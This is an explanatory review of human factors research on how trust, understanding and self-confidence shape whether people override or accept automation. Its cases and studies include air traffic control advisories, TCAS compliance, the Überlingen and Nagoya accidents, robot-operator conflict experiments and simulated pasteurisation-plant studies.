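# How trust and understanding affect whether people override automation and accept more of it

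## What trust, acceptance and levels of automation mean

Automation is technology that gathers and processes information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ask when people let automation act, when they overrule it, and whether they want it at all. For example, an air traffic controller sees two aircraft converging on a radar screen. The software draws a line ahead of one of them to propose that it turn fifteen degrees to the right. The controller can send the instruction unchanged, change it or reject it, and the aircraft keep getting closer while the controller decides.

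The software's proposal is called a resolution advisory. Controllers defer when they let it stand and override when they replace it with their own solution, but some responses fall between the two. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues simulated much the same situation. Controllers could accept the advisory, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the same aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. In one of the two simulations, they could also reject the advisory outright, which let them move the other aircraft. A five-degree adjustment is hardly an override, while a left turn in place of a right turn plainly is one, so anyone counting overrides has to decide which changes qualify.

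### Air traffic control and two kinds of conflict

En-route controllers look after aircraft between airports. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Air Traffic Controllers*, each en-route centre has its own block of airspace, and its controllers guide aircraft through it, change their paths when safety requires it, and hand them over to approach controllers near the destination.

Safety here means separation, which is keeping any two aircraft a minimum distance apart. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sets a horizontal and a vertical minimum. Meeting either one is enough, so one aircraft may fly directly over another if the vertical minimum is met. The FAA's *Radar Separation* sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) for most en-route traffic and 3 nautical miles in some lower airspace close to a radar. The FAA's *Altitude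 Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet for most aircraft up to about 41,000 feet.

A traffic conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than the minimum separation. *Conflict Detection*, an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, works through an example. One aircraft is 100 nautical miles from the point where two routes cross and flies at 400 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. A second aircraft is 20 miles further back but 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile a minute. When the first aircraft reaches the crossing, the gap is 5 miles. The gap then keeps shrinking, partly because the second aircraft is still faster, so the controller has to turn one of them or change its speed or altitude. Some control centres already have a tool that does this arithmetic for a chosen pair of aircraft and may suggest a turn.

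A human-automation conflict occurs when a person and a system pursue incompatible goals or actions. Suppose the software proposes a right turn and the controller intends a left turn. Either turn would solve the traffic conflict, but the aircraft can make only one of them. Human-automation conflicts also occur outside air traffic control. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, had people steer a ground robot by joystick towards a target so that they could read the writing on it. During the task, a low-battery event triggered a safety procedure that took over the steering and drove the robot back to base, which conflicted with the operator's goal of identifying the target.

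Dehais and colleagues define conflict more broadly, as the impossibility of reaching a goal that matters. By that definition, bad weather or a confusing display can cause a conflict, just as another agent can. The narrower sense, conflict between a person and a system, is the one relevant to overriding. Pizziol (2013), in *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems*, attributes such conflicts to both parties being able to decide and act, possibly inconsistently.

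### Trust, understanding and use

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either what people feel about a machine or what they do with it. Scholars have also used the word both ways. Some define trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few as the state of dependence that results. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, sort these definitions using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They class trust in automation as an attitude, specifically that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed.

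Trust needs to be defined separately from the act of depending on a machine. Otherwise, the claim that trust makes people depend on machines would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. Lee and See add that workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, so a researcher who infers trust from behaviour will attribute their effects to trust.

A person can trust a system and still override it. Suppose a controller has worked with an advisory tool for a year and has never seen it propose an unsafe turn. Today it proposes a right turn, toward a thunderstorm that a pilot has just reported. The tool has no weather data. The controller turns the aircraft left but trusts the tool as much as before, because it did what it was built to do. A controller may also doubt an advisory but accept it because four other aircraft need attention. Lee and See describe operators who trust the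 automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

Dependence on automation takes two forms, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system says to act, as when a driver brakes at a collision warning. Reliance is refraining from action when the system is silent or in charge, as when a driver does not brake because no warning has sounded. Frequent false alarms give people a reason to stop complying, while missed hazards give them a reason to stop relying on the system's silence, so a single figure for "use" can hide two different problems. Much of the literature, including Lee and See, uses "reliance" for both forms.

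Whether more trust is good depends on how reliable the system is. Trust is calibrated when it matches that reliability in the situation at hand. If a steering system works well on a dry motorway but poorly in snow, a driver who trusts it equally in both is poorly calibrated. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They link overtrust to misuse of automation and distrust to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. An example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

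A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does, why it does it, and where it fails. The controller in the thunderstorm example, who knew the tool lacked weather data, had a good one. Trust and mental models are related, but two people with the same correct mental model of a tool can still trust it to different degrees. Lee and See argue that trust matters most when automation is too complex for anyone to understand fully.

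Designers can try to improve people's understanding of a system through transparency, meaning how much the system shows of its goals and the reasons for them. They can also make the system's solutions familiar. Strategic conformance is the apparent match between how the machine solves a problem and how the person would. The match only has to be apparent, so an advisory that gives the controller's preferred heading still conforms, even though the program may have calculated it in a way no controller would recognise.

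Acceptance is willingness to use a system or to have it introduced. It is the loosest term in the field because researchers measure it in so many ways. In the simulator study by Westin and colleagues, "advisory acceptance" refers to what the controller did with the advisory on the screen. The controllers separately rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, a survey by an American road-safety organisation, asks which level of automation drivers would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. It separately asks how far they trust the technology to prevent crashes, and how comfortable they would be in a fully automated taxi or train. A person could reasonably be favourable in one of these answers and unfavourable in another, and none of them shows whether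 the person has bought or ridden in an automated vehicle.

### Levels of automation

The level of automation is how much of a task, especially its decisions, the machine does without the person. A single number expresses this only crudely, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a task and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a low or a high degree. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by an expert panel of the US National Research Council, treats the first two as one and so has three stages.

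Applied to the two converging aircraft, the stages look like this:

- **Information.** The system filters the radar data, predicts both paths and marks the pair that will come too close. The more of this work it does, the higher the level.
- **Decision.** The panel measures this stage by how far the system constrains the controller's choice. A tool that lists every safe heading constrains it little, and one that offers a single heading constrains it more. At the top of the scale the system chooses, and the controller has no say.
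- **Action.** Either the controller issues the instruction or the system does. The panel recognises nothing in between.

The tool in the opening scene therefore has a high level of automation for information and a fairly high level for decisions, but it leaves the action to the controller. The panel recommended roughly that arrangement for risky work. It favoured high automation of decisions where there is little uncertainty or risk, but elsewhere advised that tools should do no more than suggest a preferred option. It also wanted the controller to carry out the suggestion by hand or voice, because doing so encourages the controller to review it.

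Cars have their own scale. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, defines six levels by what the driver and the system each do while a feature is switched on.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or helps for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
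| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions and asks for help when it reaches its limits | Need not supervise, but must respond to a request to take over |
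| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full automation | Does the same wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could drive | Rides as a passenger |

Responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the system at Level 3. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety classes Tesla Autopilot, GM Super Cruise and Ford BlueCruise as Level 2. The levels describe the driver's intended role, not the driver's actual behavior, so a driver who reads messages behind the wheel of a Level 2 car still has a duty to supervise it.

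The levels also differ in how quickly a user can override the system. Up to Level 3, the system must disengage immediately when the user asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, so a passenger who asks to take over may not get control immediately.

Comparisons between controllers and drivers need some care, because "partial automation" could describe both of their systems even though the jobs left to the person are nearly opposite. The air traffic tool does much of the monitoring and leaves the controller to act, while a Level 2 car steers and brakes and leaves the driver to monitor.

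### Moderation and mediation

Claims that trust "affects" overriding can mean two things, and the statistics differ. A moderator changes the strength of an effect. Disagreement with a machine presumably makes people more likely to override it, and trust might weaken that tendency. A researcher can test this with a regression, an equation that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once:

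Override = b0 + b1 Disagreement + b2 Trust + b3 (Disagreement × Trust)

Here b0 is the rate of overriding when disagreement and trust are both zero, b1 is the effect of disagreement when trust is zero, and b2 is the effect of trust when disagreement is zero. The coefficient b3 measures moderation, which is how much the effect of disagreement changes with each added point of trust. The full effect of disagreement is therefore b1 + b3 × Trust.

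Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let disagreement be 0 or 1, let trust run from 0 to 10, and let b0 = 0.05, b1 = 0.80, b2 = 0 and b3 = −0.06. People who agree with the machine override it 5% of the time, whatever their trust. Among those who disagree, a person with no trust overrides 85% of the time and a person with full trust 25%. If b3 were zero, disagreement would raise the rate by the same 80 points for everyone. (For yes-or-no outcomes researchers often use a logistic regression, which has the same terms but works on the odds of overriding, so b3 is then no longer a simple difference in percentage points.)

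A mediator is a step through which an effect passes. The usual chain in this field runs from reliability through trust to use: the system works well, people come to trust it, and so they use it. Testing the chain takes two equations, one for each link:

Trust = a0 + a Reliability

Use = c0 + c Reliability + b Trust

The part of the effect that passes through trust is a × b. If ten more percentage points of reliability raise trust by half a point, and each point of trust raises use by six percentage points, then the increase in trust raises use by three percentage points. The coefficient c measures the effect of reliability on use that doesn't pass through trust, for instance when an employer makes a tool compulsory once it is reliable enough. Lee and See describe a chain of this kind, with trust between beliefs about the automation and the intention to rely on it.

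The two ideas predict different things. If trust only moderates, as in the invented numbers, raising it changes nothing among people who already agree with the machine. If reliability affects use only through trust, a more reliable machine will not gain users until people trust it more. Trust could play both roles. It is harder to show that trust affects use than that reliability affects trust, because experimenters can set a machine's reliability directly but can only influence trust and then measure it. Something else, such as a person's confidence in their own skill, may cause both low trust and low use.

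Four explanations of why people defer to automation, override it or refuse it use these terms. The most familiar is that people defer to systems they trust and override those they do not, and that their trust rises and falls as they watch the system succeed or fail. In a rival explanation, the mental model matters most, and people step in at the wrong moments because they do not know what the system can do. According to the strategic-conformance account, people accept a machine that solves problems as they would, and resist a different solution even when it is just as good. In the fourth explanation, people resist losing authority, and welcome a machine's help only until it takes the final decision away from them.

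## How people and automated systems come into conflict

People sometimes override a machine because they think it is wrong, but they also override or physically fight it because they do not know what it is doing. Much of the research on such conflicts comes from Toulouse, where Frédéric Dehais, Catherine Tessier and their colleagues work with pilots and robot operators.

### Conflict instead of error

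Dehais and colleagues define conflict broadly, as the impossibility of reaching a goal that matters. The causes they list include bad weather, confusing displays and other agents, as well as problems in the operator, such as a poor mental model or too little attention to spare. A goal can matter for safety, as in avoiding a collision, or because of time and money, as when a crew wants to land at the first attempt.

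The researchers prefer the concept of conflict to that of human error, which is usually defined as a gap between what the operator does and what the task requires. Measuring that gap requires a correct procedure for comparison, and sometimes nobody has written one down. Operators also adapt procedures, sometimes for the better. Experts make errors too but correct most of them, so an error need not mean that anything is going wrong between person and machine. Identifying a conflict requires only a contradiction between two points of view, not a correct procedure. This advantage is smaller in practice, because in their own robot experiment the researchers judge people by whether they followed the procedure from their training.

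Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, sort conflicts by what the two agents disagree about. Suppose both control an aircraft's altitude. If one aims for 6,000 feet and the other for 2,000, their goals contradict each other. If both aim for 5,000 feet, but one has the aircraft at 6,000 and the other at 4,000, they will steer in opposite directions while pursuing the same goal. Agents can also compete for a resource, such as engine thrust that cannot supply both the climb one agent requires and the turn the other requires. (A controller and an advisory tool that prefer different turns may agree on both goal and facts, and differ only over the method.)

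Most automation surprises, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect, stem from a disagreement between the two about facts.

### A drone in the rain

Pizziol and colleagues model such surprises with Petri nets, diagrams of how a system moves from one state to another. Places represent states, transitions represent changes of state, and tokens mark the places whose states currently hold. Arrows link places and transitions in both directions. A transition can fire only when its event occurs and every place leading into it holds enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. A transition that can never fire again is dead, which the researchers call a deadlock.

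One of their cases happened by accident in July 2011, while the French aerospace laboratory Onera was testing planning software on a helicopter drone. The drone was to fly to three waypoints in order: alpha (phase 1), beta (phase 2) and gamma (phase 3). The net has a software side, which tracks the phase the drone is flying, and a human side, which tracks the phase shown to the operators. When the drone reaches alpha, the software's token moves to phase 2 and the software sends a message. The message moves the human side's token to phase 2 only if the human side is also in its autopilot state.

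During phase 1 it began to rain, and a safety pilot took manual control with a switch whose position the software could not detect.

| What happened | Software side | Human side |
|---|---|---|
| The drone flies towards alpha | Phase 1 | Phase 1, autopilot |
| Rain starts and the safety pilot takes over | Phase 1 | Phase 1, manual |
| The pilot happens to fly over alpha | Phase 2 | Phase 1, manual; the message has no effect |
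| The rain stops and the pilot hands control back | Phase 2 | Phase 1 |

The drone then headed for beta. The operators had expected it to resume its flight to alpha, so they thought it had malfunctioned and began to panic. Nobody present, including about a dozen other team members, interpreted its behaviour correctly.

The deadlock in the net is on the human side, where the transition from phase 1 to phase 2 needs the message that the drone has reached alpha. The software has already sent that message and will not send it again. An analyst could also notice that one side is in phase 1 and the other in phase 2, but finding conflicts that way would require listing every possible mismatch in advance, which a search for dead transitions does not.

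The same analysis fits an older incident with an MD-88 airliner. The pilot set a target altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Near that altitude, the autopilot began levelling off and, as designed, disarmed the function that had triggered it. The pilot then selected a fixed rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off. With that function disarmed, nothing remained to stop the climb. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm," although it had armed before the pilot selected the climb rate.

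Designers can prevent these deadlocks by allowing only changes that both sides share, or by telling the operator about every change. Pizziol and colleagues warn that telling the operator is less certain to work, because people may miss or misread the message.

### Ten pilots who knew the autopilot

A Petri net can show where a conflict is possible, but not how a pilot will respond. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) therefore designed an autopilot, found three dead transitions in its logic, and had ten private and other non-airline pilots face the corresponding situations in a flight simulator. The pilots knew the purpose of the study. Before flying, they had to explain the autopilot's logic correctly at least twice, and they practised recovering from all three situations.

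Shortly after take-off, air traffic control told each of nine pilots to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The pilot's own aircraft was close to its maximum speed, so the autopilot climbed at 1,000 feet per minute to prevent an overspeed. Eight of the nine pilots flew too high. In the debriefing, those eight said they had not noticed the autopilot change mode or climb past their altitude. They had been busy entering new instructions.

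Later, a jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its speed limit and the autopilot disconnected. The overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm, but all ten pilots noticed the problem because they were watching the altimeter as they neared their target altitude. Seven of them corrected it in time.

In the last situation, the autopilot levelled off during a descent because the aircraft was again too fast. Of the nine pilots who faced this situation, eight noticed and one corrected it. Only one pilot said he had understood what the autopilot was doing, and the others thought it had failed.

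These pilots had an accurate mental model of the autopilot, at least at the start of the session. They could describe what it would do near maximum speed, but most did not recognise when it was doing so. The study does not show which situation was inherently hardest, because every pilot met them in the same order and the workload differed. The results suggest that teaching people how a system works is not enough if the display leaves them to infer its current state.

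### The robot that drove home

A robot experiment published by Dehais and colleagues in 2012 shows what people do when they miss such a change. The 13 participants, French defence staff with experience of operating robots, trained for 20 minutes and learned how to respond to four possible faults. If the battery was low, they were supposed to let the robot return to base immediately.

Each mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to the search area, and the participant took the joystick only to read the target. While the participant was reading it, an experimenter triggered the low-battery event. The battery icon turned orange above a "Low battery" message, the word "Supervised" flashed twice to show that the robot was now driving itself, and the mission panel changed to "Back to base". The robot drove off whenever the participant released the joystick, and the participant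 could take back control by moving it.

*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes this kind of arrangement in terms of authority over a resource. An agent may only have access to the resource, may be able to take it from the other agent, or may be guaranteed that the other cannot take it back. If each agent can take control from the other, they can keep doing so indefinitely.

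Nine of the 13 participants kept driving back to the target. They said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. The other four noticed the fault quickly and let the robot go. The measurements during the battery failure fit these accounts:

| | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery indicator | None | All |
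| Share of viewing time on the camera picture | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of screen areas viewed | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level, beats per minute | 16.8 | 3.2 |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that conflict raises stress and narrows attention, so people keep pursuing a goal that no longer makes sense. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which an operator whose attention has narrowed misses the information that would explain the conflict, so the conflict continues.

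The data support the second half of that circle better than the first. Every participant experienced the conflict, so there was no comparison group to show how gaze and heart rate would have changed without it. The four who let the robot go had also looked at more of the screen, and less at the camera picture, before the battery failed, so narrow attention may have made the nine who persisted miss the warning. The researchers ran statistical tests only on those nine, and with a sample of just 13 people, the true rate of persistence could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

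### Taking the picture away

If people overlook warnings because they are staring at something else, adding another warning may not help. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tested briefly removing what people were staring at. They randomly assigned 23 people to the same robot mission with or without this countermeasure. In the countermeasure group, when the battery failed, the robot stood still and the camera picture disappeared for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then took the picture's place for three seconds and stayed on top of the restored picture for three more.

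Without the countermeasure, 8 of 12 participants persisted. With it, all 11 noticed the battery failure and understood why the robot was leaving, and 10 let the robot leave. They spent 60% of their viewing time on the camera picture, compared with 91% in the other group, and their heart rates stayed close to resting level. Nine of the 11 looked away from the camera area during the second it was blank, and five of those nine looked straight at the battery gauge.

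This is better evidence than the comparison between the nine and the four, because help was assigned at random. It does not show which part of the help worked, because the countermeasure combined a blank screen, an explanation and a stationary robot, and no group received the explanation alone. Dehais and colleagues would use the method only for serious hazards where ordinary alerts have failed, since hiding information can itself be dangerous.

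The eleventh participant knew that the battery was low but kept going for 50 seconds, until the experiment ended, believing that enough power remained. A simple count would group this deliberate override with the behaviour of people who did not know there was anything to override, although the two have little in common.

### Überlingen and Nagoya

Two airline accidents differ in a similar way. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and gives pilots resolution advisories such as "climb" or "descend". When two aircraft both have TCAS, the units coordinate to give opposite advisories.

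The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minute before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, began telling the Tupolev crew to descend. They started down just as TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told them to climb and told the Boeing crew to descend, which the Boeing crew did. "It says: climb," the Tupolev's copilot remarked. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller repeated the instruction and said the other aircraft was to their right, when it was on their left. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS called for a faster climb, and the copilot again pointed out that it said to climb.

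The Tupolev crew had heard the advisory and understood what it told them to do. Four of the five people in the cockpit had taken TCAS training within the previous two years. But they misjudged which instruction took priority and where the other aircraft was going. The navigator expected it to pass beneath them. The regulations on TCAS gave the crew poor guidance on priority. The BFU found them incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes, along with the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night while the other rested.

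On 26 April 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 struggled against their autopilot while approaching Nagoya, Japan. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it. The crew then switched on the autopilot with that mode still active, and the first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending. In response, the autopilot tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, further and further towards a climb. Pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot in that mode. When the crew gave up the landing, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

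The Nagoya crew knew that the go-around mode was on, but Japan's accident investigation commission concluded that they did not sufficiently understand how to override the autopilot. It partly blamed unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual. The Nagoya crew misunderstood the machine itself, while the Tupolev crew misunderstood its place in a larger system of controllers, rules and other aircraft. A clearer autopilot display might have helped at Nagoya, but the Tupolev crew already had a very clear instruction from TCAS.

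### How often pilots follow TCAS

The rules now explicitly state that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from BAZL, Switzerland's civil aviation office. Many pilots do not follow the advisories correctly, though how many depends on the method of counting.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined how pilots respond to collision-avoidance advisories. The study, done for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used twelve months of radar data from the busiest European airspace, recorded before mid-2020 and covering more than nine million flight hours. It first applied the industry's standard criteria to 1,032 advisories. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots were following 38% of them correctly. The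 response was too weak in 24% of cases and excessive in 5%, and in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction.

Eight seconds is very little time to reverse an aircraft's vertical movement. The researchers therefore devised a second method that allows five seconds for the pilot to react and three for a normal acceleration. For an advisory to climb, the aircraft must then reach at least this vertical speed, in feet per minute:

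Required speed = speed at the time of the advisory + (3 × 483) − 300

The 483 is the expected gain in vertical speed each second, in feet per minute, and the 300 allows for imprecise radar data. The requirement never exceeds 1,200 feet per minute. An aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute would need to be climbing at about 150 feet per minute after eight seconds. That response would be too weak under the standard criteria, but it counts as following under the revised method.

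Under the revised method, pilots followed 55% of 894 advisories, responded weakly to another 31%, and changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction in only 1%. Most of the "opposite" responses in the first count came from aircraft told to level off, many of which were still climbing or descending when the eight seconds ended. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots and controllers repeated the 34% figure as the share of advisories in which crews manoeuvred the opposite way. This description makes crews who responded slowly appear to have defied the advisory.

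Allowing for reaction time does not fully explain why pilots failed to follow advisories. By either method, they followed advisories to climb or descend, rather than level off, in no more than about a third of cases. They also ignored advisories at high altitude, not just at low altitude, where they can more easily see the other aircraft and may rely on their own eyes. Above 29,000 feet, pilots followed just 4 of 28 climb advisories by the strict method.

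Radar data cannot show why pilots do not follow TCAS advisories, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate this. They mention a common view that pilots told to level off often wait until they reach an altitude that air traffic control uses. Gaps in training are another possible reason. *TCAS RA Survey*, which summarises a study of advisories that pilots did not follow, reports that training covers the rarer manoeuvres, such as climbing or descending through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. But only about 5% of the pilots involved in such events reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of recent training can explain few of these cases. The pilots' and controllers' federations want recurrent training to improve understanding of how TCAS works. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the advisory, which would benefit pilots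 who are willing to comply but respond too slowly or too weakly.

### Understanding without a measure of trust

Poor understanding can lead people to override automation. Understanding includes knowing how a system works, noticing what it is doing now, and knowing when its instruction takes priority. The simulator pilots knew how the system worked but often did not notice what it was doing. At Überlingen, the crew heard what TCAS advised and still followed the controller. Better understanding does not always lead people to defer to the system, either. One participant in the countermeasure group knew that the battery was low and still kept the robot at its task.

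Neither robot experiment measured trust, so how much it contributed is unknown. The nine participants who kept taking back the joystick said they did not understand the robot, but they may also have trusted it less than the four who let it go. Someone who trusted the robot might have released the joystick without knowing about the battery, assuming the robot had a good reason to leave. Researchers could test this by measuring trust before the mission and checking whether it predicts who releases the joystick among people who have missed the warning.

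## The view that trust decides whether people defer or override

Since the 1980s, researchers working with simulated factories have asked operators to rate their trust in the automation, which the Toulouse experimenters did not do. They think people leave control to automation they trust and take over when they distrust it. They accept that understanding helps, but they argue that nobody fully understands a complicated machine and its operators still have to decide whether to let it act. Similarly, a patient who cannot check a surgeon's reasoning has to rely heavily on whether the surgeon seems competent and well-meaning.

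### From people to machines

The first detailed version of this view came from Muir, a doctoral student in Neville Moray's research group in Toronto. According to *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020), Muir combined two existing accounts of trust between people. In Barber's account, people expect the natural and social order to persist, and they expect others to do their jobs competently and to put certain duties before their own interests. Rempel and colleagues described how trust grows between partners. People first learn to predict what a partner will do, then come to see the partner as dependable, and finally have faith in them even in situations that past experience does not cover.

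Muir applied both accounts to machines. An operator might notice that an automatic pump always delivers the right flow, conclude that the pump is dependable, and eventually expect it to work in conditions where it has never been used.

One objection is that trust between people is largely about motives, and a pump has none. Lee and See reply that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway. They accept that the relationship is one-sided, because a pump will not behave better to earn someone's trust, as a colleague might.

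They also describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which people running a simulated plant could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. The same program ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to people's decision whether to hand over the pump when they thought a machine would run it. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators feel solely responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a colleague. If so, trust may matter more when people decide whether to delegate to a machine than to another person.

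### The milk plant experiments

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the theory in two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the plant and repeated the work. In Lee's version, raw milk flowed from a vat through a heater. Milk that came out at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as pasteurised, cooler milk went back to the vat, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. Operators had to pasteurise as much milk as possible. They controlled the heating by hand, but could either type in flow rates for the pump or switch it to automatic.

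Following the original design, Lee varied the pump's reliability in controlled ways. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, always delivered 10% too much, or varied at random around the request. Its display was accurate, consistently too high, or randomly wrong. These combinations gave nine versions of the plant. After each run, operators answered questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a 100-millimetre line.

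Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less often they checked it. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

When one function of a component worked badly, operators also trusted another function of that component less, but they did not lose trust in independent components. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for EUROCONTROL, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) give the example of a pump with a bad display and a good control system. Operators came to distrust the control system too. Kelly and colleagues warn that such distrust could lead people to override good decisions.

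These experiments were very small. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists two correlations between trust and use from Muir and Moray's paper, 0.71 and −0.16, each based on six operators.

Jieun Lee's replication, with Japanese students, found a correlation of 0.31 between trust and the share of time the pump was on automatic. The 324 runs came from only nine people, after Lee excluded three others whose plants had crashed. Three of the nine always ran the pump by hand and another three always left it on automatic. Much of the correlation must therefore reflect differences between people, so it is weak evidence about whether a person who loses trust will switch to manual control.

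The student operators in Lee's replication also used the automation more, running the pump on automatic 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in Muir and Moray's original study. Lee suggests that people are now more used to automation, but also that the students had little confidence in their manual control because they found it difficult.

### Trust minus self-confidence

John Lee, who later wrote the review with See, had already studied self-confidence in a similar plant under Moray's supervision. Trust alone had not explained what operators did. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study of 18 people, the correlations between trust and use ranged from −0.17 to −0.23, according to Patton's list, so operators who trusted the automation more, if anything, used it slightly less.

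Lee and Moray proposed that operators compare the machine with themselves. They use the automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the job, and otherwise take manual control. People also differ in their general leaning towards or against automation, so a simple version of the rule is:

Preference for automation = Trust − Self-confidence + Personal leaning

A positive result means the person leaves the machine in charge.

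Suppose two air traffic controllers receive the same resolution advisory, and neither generally leans toward the tool or toward their own solutions. On a scale from 0 to 10, Maria's trust in the tool is 8 and her confidence in her own solutions is 9. Jonas's trust is 6 and his self-confidence is 4. Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives Maria a preference of −1, so she overrides the advisory, and gives Jonas a preference of +2, so he defers to it. A researcher who measured only trust would find that the more trusting controller overrode the tool.

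John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments that developed and tested this idea. In the first, a fault affected operators' trust over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred. In the second, Lee used a time-series model, which predicts behaviour at each point from what has happened up to then. Trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. In the third, Lee replicated this result with different faults and found that the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it.

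Those high percentages reflect self-confidence and personal bias as well as trust, so they do not show how much trust contributed. They are also consistent with the weak correlations in the 1992 study, because the correlations compare different people, while the time-series model follows the same people over time. Trust could help predict when a particular person will switch automation off even if it is a poor guide to who uses automation most.

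Other studies support the role of self-confidence. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid for drivers. The aid's errors reduced trust and use more among people driving in a familiar city, where they were more confident of finding their own way. In another study, people were more confident in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

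That last result shows that self-confidence may not reflect skill. According to Patton, Riley found in 1995 that self-confidence influenced how much people used automation but was not an accurate measure of their competence, and that their accuracy without help was unrelated to how much they used it. A controller with perfectly calibrated trust may therefore override good advice because she overrates herself. If Maria's own solutions deserve a 6, correcting her self-confidence would change her decision without changing her trust in the tool.

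The rule also assumes that the two ratings share a scale, so that one more point of trust offsets one more point of self-confidence. People may not use the ratings that way. A less restrictive test would estimate the effects of trust and self-confidence separately and check whether they are equal and opposite.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See's account is broader than the rule. In their account, trust guides people where their understanding runs out or no procedure covers the situation, and it rests on three kinds of information:

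- **Performance** is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. A controller might know that a tool's last fifty advisories were safe.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. The controller might know that the tool predicts paths from radar data and the current wind.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether it is now being used for that. The controller might know that they meant it for cruising aircraft, not for aircraft diverting around storms.

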